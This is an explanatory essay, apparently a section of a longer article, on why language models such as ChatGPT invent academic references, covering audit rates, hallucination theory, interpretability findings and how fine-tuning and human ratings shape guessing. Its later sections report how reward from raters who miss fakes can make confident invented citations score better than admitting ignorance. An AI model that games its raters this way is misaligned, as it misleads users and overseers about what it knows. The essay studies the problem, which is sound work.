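Cutting the hallucination rate from 41% to 21% still left something made up in about one closed-domain answer in five, which is too many to justify the word "rarely", even for summaries. If each answer had an independent 21% chance of containing an invention, a customer who asked for five summaries would have had a 69% chance of getting at least one with something made up.

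If training had also halved the rate of invented references, the rate without that training would have been twice ChatGPT's. That would be 62% for the kidney-medicine audit, which found 31%, and 94% for Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who found 47%. Both are possible, but the 55% that Walters and Wilder found would require a rate of 110%, which is impossible. Training therefore cannot have halved the rate of invented references, at least on the topics Walters and Wilder tested.

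This explanation is enough to show that invented references need not be rare, but it cannot by itself account for a rate as high as 55%. The improvement on summaries must have carried over to references only partly, if at all.

### Counting answers and counting references

The 21% and the 55% also count different things. OpenAI counted answers with any invention in them, while Walters and Wilder counted individual references.

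If a model invents each reference with probability p, independently of the others, a list of n references is entirely real with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At GPT-3.5's rate of 55%, the probability for a list of ten is 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 3,000. At GPT-4's rate of 18%, it is 0.82¹⁰, or about one in seven.

The choice of unit changes how large an improvement looks. GPT-4 invented references at about a third of GPT-3.5's rate, but the share of ten-reference lists containing at least one invented reference would have fallen only from nearly 100% to 86%. A yes-or-no label like OpenAI's, applied to each list, would have hidden most of the improvement.

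GPT-4 also gave longer reference lists in Walters and Wilder's study, averaging 9.9 references per paper compared with 5.3 for GPT-3.5. Multiplying these by the fabrication rates gives about 2.9 invented references in a typical GPT-3.5 paper and 1.8 in a typical GPT-4 paper. The number of invented references per paper therefore fell by about 40%, while the rate per reference fell by two thirds.

The same formula also works in reverse. If 21% of ten-reference lists contained an invented reference, the model would be inventing just 2.3% of its references. The 55% rate, which is also measured per reference, is about 24 times as high as that, but less than three times as high as the original 21%. This conversion still does not make the two results comparable, because the 21% describes summaries and similar tasks by InstructGPT, while the 55% describes references by ChatGPT.

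### Why independence is only an approximation

The calculations assume that every reference is equally likely to be invented and that one invention does not affect the next. The audits contradict the first assumption. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the articles it cited but only 23% of the books, so a list of famous books is much more reliable than a list of articles.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 64% of lists contained ten articles and the other 36% contained ten books. The average fabrication rate would still be 55%, but about 2.6% of the lists would be entirely real, nearly 80 times the share calculated above. Almost all of those would be lists of books. Differences between subjects have a similar effect, because real references are concentrated in lists on well-known topics.

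Earlier errors can also affect later ones. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination over several turns of conversation, counted how often models repeated incorrect references from their first answer. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%) and the older GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299 (5%). With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 repeated 12.5% and GPT-5 repeated 9%. The researchers took this as support for the hypothesis that a model builds on its own mistakes. These results are weaker evidence about a single list, because a model would normally avoid giving the same reference twice in one list.

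The orthopaedic audit of GPT-5 by Bernstein and colleagues allows a rough check on whether errors in different references were independent. About 49% of the references were correct in every detail, and the answers had 7.8 references on average. If errors were independent, about 0.4% of lists that long would be completely correct, or one or two answers out of 350. The actual number was 28. Part of the excess may come from short lists, which are more likely to be flawless, but some of it probably comes from errors clustering in particular answers.

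The 0.03% figure is probably too low, because clustering makes entirely real lists more common, along with entirely fake ones. Invented references are still not rare, since the 55% is a direct count and does not assume independence.

### The different models called InstructGPT

The claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same way as InstructGPT needs qualifying, because the name "InstructGPT" covered several models. OpenAI used RLHF to train the ones in the research paper. According to an index of models it published later, it did not use RLHF for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which customers could use through the API in 2022. It fine-tuned those two on answers written by people and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7.

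This method uses human ratings more simply than RLHF does, because the model only learns to imitate a fixed set of good answers. OpenAI returned to reinforcement learning with text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT.

| Model | Base model | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT in the research paper | GPT-3 | SFT, then RLHF |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Fine-tuning on people's answers and top-rated model answers |
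| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuning on people's answers and top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | SFT with dialogues, then RLHF |

Researchers also used the names inconsistently. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) calls text-davinci-003 "InstructGPT", while Agrawal and colleagues call it "GPT-3". A reader who compares results by name alone could mistake one model for two, or attribute the 21% to a model that OpenAI's contractors never rated.

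These differences are a good reason not to apply the 21% to ChatGPT, but they are a weak explanation for a high rate of invented references because it is unclear whether they made ChatGPT worse. A newer base model might recall more facts, but OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT was often excessively verbose, and longer answers have more room for errors. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to test an InstructGPT model and ChatGPT on the same open-domain task.

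### Biographies checked claim by claim

Min and colleagues ran such a test with text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name. Neither model could search the web, so both had to answer from memory.

Freelancers then split each biography into single claims. To save time, they started from a draft by text-davinci-003. The split was necessary because ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 claims, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. Other freelancers compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. For a tenth of the biographies, two people labelled the claims separately, and they agreed on 96% of text-davinci-003's claims and 90% of ChatGPT's.

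A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. A model's score is the average for the biographies it wrote, and requests it declined are not counted.

| Result | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Requests declined | 0.5% | 14.2% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 42.5% | 58.3% |

ChatGPT was therefore considerably more accurate per claim. Part of its lead could come from declining the hardest requests, which the score does not penalise, but not all of it. If text-davinci-003 had also skipped 14.2% of the people, and every claim it made about them had been unsupported, its score would have risen to about 49%, still 9 points below ChatGPT's. ChatGPT also leads, by 50% to 42%, if each declined request counts as a biography with no supported claims.

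But ChatGPT also made more claims per biography. About 43% of text-davinci-003's claims and 32% of ChatGPT's were labelled "not supported", and irrelevant claims made up the rest of the shortfall. Multiplying these rates by the number of claims gives roughly 11 unsupported claims per biography for both models. ChatGPT's rate was lower because it added correct claims.

Grading each biography as a single pass or fail would probably have shown no improvement, because the biographies averaged about 11 unsupported claims and nearly all of them, from either model, would have failed. OpenAI's closed-domain tasks were easier to pass without errors, since a model can write a short summary without inventing anything.

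ChatGPT's score also fell steeply with obscurity, from about 80% for the people mentioned most often in pretraining text to 16% for those mentioned least. Many scholarly articles are also rarely mentioned in such text, so the scores for obscure people may be a better guide to references than the average. Claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with well-documented facts, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

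Other automatic checks also ranked ChatGPT above InstructGPT, though the size of its lead varied. *OpenFActScore* (2025) used freely available language models to split biographies collected by Min and colleagues into claims and check each one. ChatGPT scored 46.5% and InstructGPT 35.9%. The two automatic methods that Min and colleagues developed had given ChatGPT a lead of about 19 points.

Accuracy on biographies is still an imperfect guide to accuracy on references. By the automatic methods, GPT-4's biographies were about as accurate per claim as ChatGPT's, although they contained 61 claims each, compared with 37 for ChatGPT. Yet in Walters and Wilder's audit, GPT-4 invented references at only a third of GPT-3.5's rate. ChatGPT's lead over text-davinci-003 on biographies therefore does not prove that it invented fewer references.

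### More accurate, with more complaints

The best available comparison suggests that ChatGPT was more accurate than its closest predecessor on at least one open-domain task. It was probably also improving while people were complaining about it. In March 2023, OpenAI wrote that its GPT-3.5 models had been hallucinating less with each revision, and it compared GPT-4 with three earlier versions of ChatGPT. Users who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 may therefore have seen more errors than the auditors who tested it the following April.

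Complaints can rise even as errors per request fall, because the number of complaints also depends on how many people ask and how many of them check. Suppose 1,000 people each asked an older model for one reference, and it invented 80% of them. 800 people would have a fake reference. If 100,000 people then each asked ChatGPT for one, and it invented 55%, 55,000 people would have a fake reference. That is almost 70 times as many, even though the newer model would be more accurate.

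ChatGPT drew more than a million users within days. Marcus and Davis argued in Communications of the ACM that it was not particularly more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3 and made the same kinds of mistakes. The difference, in their view, was the attention it received. They had spent three years thinking about how to test such models, including on simple arithmetic, but had never thought to ask whether one could count. Members of the public soon did, and found that ChatGPT could not reliably count to four.

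A few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta opened Galactica, a model designed for scientific text, to the public. Its errors drew such fierce criticism that Meta withdrew the public version within 48 hours. Galactica had not gone through OpenAI's training, so its reception supports the idea that public release exposes a model's faults quickly, whichever company made it.

The number of users cannot explain the high rate of invented references in the audits, however. Walters and Wilder checked every reference, so they would have found the same 55% if nobody else had ever used ChatGPT. Wide use does explain why the problem became famous and why it seemed to arrive suddenly.

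Invented references were also unusually likely to draw complaints because they are easy to check. Agrawal and colleagues searched the web for the exact titles that models produced and counted a title as invented if nothing came up. When four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, each agreed with the search on at least 99. Checking a claim about an obscure person's career takes longer and is often inconclusive.

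The GPT-4 system card warns that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who get correct answers on subjects they know start to trust the model on subjects they don't.

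## Why a language model can produce a reference that does not exist

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text but does not give it a list of papers to consult. When a user asks for sources without supplying any, the model predicts the references in the same way. Each part of a reference can therefore be a good guess even if no real work matches the whole reference.

### One reference, piece by piece

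In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One reference it gave was correctly formatted, but the paper did not exist. Niimi traced several parts of the reference to real publications. Niimi did not report the model's probabilities, so the reasons given here for each part are a reconstruction.

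1. The author list begins with Chitturi and Raghunathan, two names from a real study. Once the first name is in place, a name that often follows it in the training text becomes much more likely.
2. The year is 2010. In this style a year almost always follows the authors, and many different years would suit the topic.
3. The title opens with "RFM and CLV", as the title of another real paper does (CLV is customer lifetime value). The rest, "Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", is invented, but it would suit a great many business papers.
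4. The journal name, *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, comes from a third publication and fits the subject.
5. The volume, issue and pages, 12(1), 1–10, are invented. They look normal because the first article in an issue often starts on page 1.

Niimi did not ask for DOIs, which the model would have had to produce character by character. The opening characters of a DOI identify the publisher and recur in thousands of references, but the rest belongs to one article. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista describe a test in which Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 102 references from GPT-3.5. About 75% of the works were real, but only 32.7% of the DOIs were correct in the natural sciences and 8.5% in the humanities.

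The probability of the whole reference is a product, in which the bar means "given":

P(reference) = P(authors) × P(year | authors) × P(title | authors, year) × …

The model generates a reference without checking it against a record of real papers. Suppose a field has 500 papers, and the model has learned 20 suitable choices for each of four parts of a reference but not which choices belong together. At most about 0.3% of the 20⁴ (160,000) possible combinations are real. A model is much more accurate when it has learned which parts belong together. For example, after "Kahneman and Tversky (1979)", "Prospect Theory" is by far the most likely title.

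Writing one piece of text at a time does not necessarily cause a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be written as probabilities for each next piece. A model with perfect knowledge of the literature could therefore write piece by piece and name only real papers. Kalai and Vempala accept that limited computing power may make this harder in practice.

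### A common format and a rare title

A model's training data contains far more examples of the format of a reference than of any particular title. A million papers with 40 references each would provide 40 million examples of the format, but the title of a paper cited by ten of them would appear in only ten of those references.

Very small models can produce the format of a reference and little else. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with a billion parameters, produced 215 references, and only 22 could be verified. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B, a larger model from Alibaba, used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

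The ordinary models often fabricated citations even though Smith and colleagues had set them to take the most probable piece of text at every step, so the fabrications were not unlucky random choices.

Niimi's main test shows which parts of a real reference a model learns first. GPT-4.1 gave 100 references on 20 computer science topics. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 cited real works but contained errors, and 17 cited works that did not exist. Among the 68, titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volumes and pages were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a title and first author in ordinary text, whereas page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

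The advantage for titles is partly built into the test, because Niimi decided whether a work existed mainly by matching its title. The results for years are also doubtful, because GPT-4.1 may have copied 2023 from the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a sample entry with that date. All four representative errors that Niimi prints are dated 2023. Niimi instead concluded that the model guesses a typical year for the topic, having found almost no relation between a paper's citation count and the accuracy of its year.

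A model can also blend famous papers. GPT-4.1 produced a reference titled "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with authors from Ian Goodfellow's work on generative adversarial networks, a way of training two models against each other. Goodfellow is the lead author of two highly cited papers with nearly identical titles, from 2014 and 2020, but neither has this title. Frequent exposure to a paper in training helps less when several real records are so similar.

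### The lower bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala proved that some models must hallucinate even if their training text contains no errors. Their example is a sentence saying that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor should give such sentences a reasonable probability, because people write them. But a sentence that a model generates about a random person and restaurant will almost certainly be false.

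The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts. It excludes facts that can be worked out, such as whether 17 is less than 252,395. It assumes that each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another.

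The model must also be close to *calibrated*. Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to generated text: if a model generates certain pieces of information with a given probability, they should appear in real text about that often on average. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training documents, the simplest version of their bound is:

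h ≥ m − c − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here h is the hallucination rate, the share of generated statements that are false. The number of training documents is n, and m is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n. The model's miscalibration is c, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. F/H is the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones.

Suppose there are a million training documents and 200,000 facts appear exactly once, so m is 0.2. Let the miscalibration be 0.02, and let there be a million plausible falsehoods for every truth. Then:

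h ≥ 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.1727

At least 17% of the model's statements of this kind would be false.

The share of facts seen only once estimates how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the documents contain a fact found nowhere else in the collection, about a fifth of future documents should contain a new fact. A calibrated model must therefore sometimes generate statements it has not seen. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates are false.

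Kalai and Vempala also showed that a general lower bound could not be much higher. They constructed a calibrated model that mixes facts from the training text with random unseen statements, and with high probability it hallucinates at a rate no higher than m. This model would be useless as a chatbot, but it shows that calibration alone does not force a higher rate.

### References are a different case

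The theorem does not explain most invented references. Kalai and Vempala expected few publications to appear only once in a large training collection, because authors and institutions want to advertise them. Even a paper that nobody cites may appear on an author's CV, a university website and several indexes. Very recent papers are an exception.

If m in the example were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the right-hand side would be negative, and the bound would allow a hallucination rate of zero. Kalai and Vempala therefore concluded that there was no inherent statistical need for models to invent references. They suggested limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model has to store many other kinds of information in the same parameters.

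They did not count how often references appear in a real training collection, so this is only an expectation. Developers also remove duplicate text, which could leave fewer copies of a reference in the training data than on the web. But unless most references appear only once, the theorem cannot explain a fabrication rate like the 55% that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5.

Kalai and Vempala also saw no clear statistical reason for closed-domain hallucinations, in which a model's answer adds information that isn't in the text it was given, because a program that can check answers against that text can discard the ones that add to it.

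### Generating statements and judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In an example that closely resembles an invented reference, they asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two gave different titles. All three answers had the wrong title and year.

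Their central result connects producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − V/E − δ

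V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration at that one threshold as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the falsehoods and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid statements, so its test error rate is 10%. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so the model must generate these falsehoods at least 10% of the time. The rejected valid statements make up 10% of the training text and lie below the threshold. If δ is zero, 10% of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. There are too few valid statements to fill much of that 10%, so most of it is false. The total generation error rate is therefore about 20%, twice the test error rate.

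Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model put too much or too little of its total probability above the threshold, shifting some of it would improve its predictions, and training rewards such improvements.

The 2023 result is then a special case. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate holds only for very large training sets, because the full formula subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The subtracted term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

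The newer theory also covers models that cannot represent a pattern, however much text they are trained on. A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Limited capacity to store references could similarly cause errors, even for papers that appear many times in training. Kalai and colleagues did not test this.

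### How often a paper is cited

Research on other kinds of facts had already found that models make more errors on rare ones. According to Smith and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions about a person or thing more accurately when more training documents mentioned it. Mallen and colleagues found that a model's memory was reliable only for popular subjects.

Smith and colleagues tested references directly. They scored each one for accuracy and relevance, and fitted this formula to the 16 models with suitable designs and published sizes:

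quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Around the middle of the curve, the score rises by about 0.35 when the model is ten times as large and by about 0.11 when the topic has ten times as many works. To reach the same score on a topic with a tenth as many works, a model would need to be about twice as large.

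DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. Smith and colleagues estimated that a model would have to be about 30 times as large to reach 0.90 on the second topic, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond any model they tested.

They also looked up the citation counts of the papers that each model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model could recall less famous papers, as one would expect if capacity was the limit. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts interfere with one another. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. Their results fit this explanation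 but do not prove it.

The formula explains about 60% of the variation between results, so other factors matter too. Nobody outside the companies could see the training data, so the researchers used the number of published works on a topic to estimate how often it appeared there. The lead researcher co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four researchers tested the service against human judgments and found that it never passed a fake reference as real, though it missed some real ones.

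Niimi also found that, among the real works, GPT-4.1's references matched the true details more closely when the works had more citations, with a correlation of 0.75. Niimi estimated that reliable recall began at about 90 citations and near-perfect recall at about 1,250, but these estimates are rough because they come from one model and 100 references. Both studies tested models much newer than GPT-3.5, so their thresholds do not apply to ChatGPT in 2022. The pattern still helps explain why ChatGPT did so much better on books than on articles.

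### Known and unknown names

A model could avoid some fabricated citations if it detected that it had too little information to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of this detection in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

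Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, revealed some components that responded almost only to known names and others that responded almost only to unknown ones. One of the components for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

Strengthening the "unknown" signal in the smaller Gemma model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions. The same change made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. Across all the questions, though, strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, and most effects were weaker in larger models.

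The researchers found the signals in the pretrained model, before it was trained as a chatbot, but the signals also affected the chatbot version. Pretraining therefore seems to give a model some information about the limits of its recall, which later training can use.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default, and features that switch the circuit off when the model recognises the subject. The model may therefore answer when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues call such failures "misfires" and say they can cause hallucinations.

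This could explain some references that pair a real expert with an invented article. The expert's name may be familiar enough to trigger an answer, even though the model cannot retrieve anything the expert wrote on the topic. But Ferrando and colleagues did not test references, and nobody has shown that the ChatGPT of 2022 had the same mechanism.

### Models that decline or search

The mathematical bounds do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does simple calculations and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in their sense, because its answers do not follow the distribution of real text. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT further after pretraining, which can reduce calibration, so a bound for calibrated models does not give ChatGPT's error rate.

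The 2023 proof does not cover prompts or the option to decline to answer. The 2025 version covers both, but it still assumes that the model imitates its training data, including how often "I don't know" appears in it. A developer can train a model to decline more often than that.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the 2023 bound, which assumes less about how likely the unseen facts are, sets no meaningful limit once the training collection is large enough. The version in the worked example avoids this problem only by assuming more about those likelihoods.

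A model with search can look up a title instead of recalling it. Smith and colleagues recommend search for topics too rare for a model to recall reliably. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a database could help even if it contained only the training text, because the model could look up a reference it had seen but failed to store accurately. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models that search. If a search misses the right paper and the model then answers from memory, it can still invent a reference.

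## Why training on human ratings did not remove the invented references

Pretraining gave ChatGPT's base model the ability to invent references, but OpenAI then trained it further on example answers and human ratings. In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI gave three reasons why plausible but false answers were still hard to fix:

1. Reinforcement learning had no "source of truth".
2. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
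3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while people write the example answers from what they know themselves.

The post gave no data on any of these, but other researchers have since explained the arguments and tested some of them. Supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, so any bad habits the model learned from it are already present when the ratings begin to affect the model.

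### Copying a reference the model never learned

Suppose a contractor has to write an example answer to the request "Recommend a paper on how sharks regrow their teeth". She searches, finds the real 2016 article by Liam Rasch, Kyle Martin and others, and writes out the full reference, so her answer is true and useful.

What the model learns from the contractor's answer depends on what it learned in pretraining. If it can already recall the article, the example teaches it to respond to such requests with papers it remembers. If it never learned the article, nothing in its parameters connects the question to those authors and that title, but training still makes the contractor's words more probable. The model could memorise this one reference, which wouldn't help it answer other questions. Or it could learn to write suitable surnames, a year and a fitting title whenever someone asks for a paper,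 which would lead it to invent references for other requests too.

The contractor cannot prevent this by checking her facts, because even a correct answer does harm if the model never learned the article. "I don't know" would be a better example in that case, but a worse one if the model did learn the article, and she cannot tell whether it did.

Leo Gao described the problem in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. ("Behavior cloning" means training a model to imitate people's examples, as SFT does.) His argument fits in one line of probability:

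P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h)

In the shark example, h is the article on the contractor's screen, which the model cannot see. The sum runs over every article that might have been there. A model that imitates her as well as possible without seeing the screen gives each answer this probability, which is the same as picking a plausible article at random and writing as if it were on the screen. The contractor expressed no doubt because she had none, so the model's invented reference shows no doubt either. Gao added that nothing in the output reveals that information was missing.

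### Schulman's lecture and Goldberg's note

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. In April 2023 he gave a lecture at Berkeley on reinforcement learning and truthfulness. The Decoder reported that he explained the copying problem by treating the facts a model learned in pretraining as a kind of knowledge graph, or network of linked facts.

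One of his examples was the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so the example teaches it only to give correct answers when asked. Another was the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the film *Solo* is missing from the pretraining text, an example that gives the title teaches the model to answer without knowing. Wrong example answers can also teach the model to withhold facts it has.

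Schulman expected the problem to be worse when developers trained a small model on a larger model's answers, as with the Alpaca model. The small model stores fewer facts, so more of the copied answers would depend on facts it lacks.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg expanded on the lecture the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023). He distinguished requests based on a supplied text, requests for facts from the model's memory, and requests for creative writing. He argued that "supervised training teaches the model to lie", but only when the model has to answer from memory. A contractor who summarises an article uses the same text that the model receives, so her answer need not contain anything the model lacks.

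This distinction helps answer a reader's objection under Goldberg's note. The reader did not understand why people were saying that SFT causes hallucination when OpenAI had found that the SFT model hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and InstructGPT. But OpenAI had measured hallucination on closed-domain tasks, for which Goldberg considered SFT very effective. The same training could therefore make a model more faithful to a supplied article and also more willing to invent references from memory. The reader was right, however, that Goldberg had offered an argument but no experiment.

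Another reader questioned whether the argument applied when fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, because the model might then learn the missing fact, as it learns facts in pretraining.

### Experiments with unfamiliar examples

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this by varying how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts that were new to the model. The model learned these facts more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge, and it hallucinated more as it learned them. Teaching a model a missing fact through fine-tuning may therefore make its other answers less reliable. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a "forgetting law" among its equations.

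If new facts take longer to learn, many passes through the same examples should be riskier than a few. Ouyang and colleagues found that the SFT baseline began to get worse at predicting unseen example answers after the first of its 16 passes, but they kept training it because this improved its scores from the reward model and from people. The model that went on to reinforcement learning had only two passes, so overlong training is a less likely explanation for InstructGPT's errors.

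Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, hypothesised that a model asked a question beyond its knowledge falls back on a "blind guess", the mix of answers that best fits all the unfamiliar training examples at once. For example, if 95 of 100 unfamiliar training answers give a reference and the other five are admissions of ignorance, a model that cannot work out the individual answers fits them best by giving some reference about 95% of the time.

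The researchers used Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and short trivia questions. To find out which questions were unfamiliar, they had the pretrained model answer each one 12 times and counted its errors. They then fine-tuned three versions:

- The first learned the correct answer to every question.
- The second learned the correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
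- The third learned "I don't know" for the same number of questions as the second, but chosen at random.

As new questions became less familiar, the first version gave more wrong answers, although every answer in its training data was correct, while the second replied "I don't know" more often. The third said "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The training data therefore had to pair admissions of ignorance with the questions that this particular model could not answer.

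A multiple-choice experiment showed more directly how a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's predictions on hard new questions became roughly even too. When half of those correct answers were B and half were C, its predictions moved towards B and C.

These results support the mechanism OpenAI described, but they do not show how much it contributed to ChatGPT's invented references. Kang and colleagues trained a much smaller model for specific tasks and fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. Measuring the effect on ChatGPT would also require knowing which of OpenAI's example answers contained facts that its base model had never learned.

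### Scoring without a source of truth

Goldberg thought that reinforcement learning could correct the habit, because made-up answers would get bad scores in the long run. This requires the scorer to recognise that an answer is made up.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning included no such check. A fabricated citation would get a low score only if a contractor noticed it and the reward model then learned to recognise similar cases. In the abstract of a later talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) called the method "a chain of approximations" and warned that every step can take the outcome further from what the developer wanted.

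The rating process could miss invented references in several ways. A contractor might rank nine answers to one prompt, and if each contained five references, a full check would take 45 searches. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so a second person would rarely catch a fake that the first had missed. It also encouraged contractors to mark two answers of similar quality as tied, then left the ties out of the reward model's training. If a contractor marked a tie because they saw no difference between a real reference and an invented one, the reward model learned nothing from the pair.

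The reward model was also small. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters for all their models, including the largest InstructGPT, which had 175 billion, because training a larger reward model was less stable. Larger models generally recall more papers, so the reward model could probably recognise fewer real references than the largest InstructGPT could.

### When a guess scores better than "I don't know"

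A small calculation shows how much depends on the rater. All the scores in it are illustrative. Suppose a user asks for a reference, and a rater gives:

- 1 point for a reference that looks genuine
- 0.3 points for "I don't know"
- −1 point for a reference that the rater recognises as invented

Let q be the probability that the model's reference is invented, and d the probability that the rater spots an invented one. The rater catches the model with probability q × d, which costs it 2 points compared with an accepted reference. The expected score for guessing is therefore:

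1 − 2qd

Guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when 1 − 2qd is greater than 0.3, which means qd is less than 0.35. The table gives the expected scores for a model with no information about the subject, which invents every reference, and for one that invents 55% of its references, the rate Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5.

| Share of invented references the rater spots (d) | Guessing, all invented | Guessing, 55% invented | "I don't know" |
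|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 35% | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 64% | −0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

Guessing is still the better strategy for a model with no information about the subject unless the rater spots at least 35% of the fakes. At GPT-3.5's rate, the threshold is about 64%. Nobody has published the share that OpenAI's contractors spotted, but it could easily have been below both thresholds, since ChatGPT's references fooled even a medical librarian for ten minutes.

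A bigger penalty is only a partial solution. If the rater spots 5% of the fakes and all the references are invented, the penalty has to exceed 13 points before "I don't know" becomes the better choice. With a penalty that large, a rater who occasionally mistook a real paper for a fake would also teach the model to withhold good references.

OpenAI's contractors ranked answers, however, and only these rankings trained the reward model. For each pair, training reduced this quantity:

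−log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If raters prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, training pushes the difference towards ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

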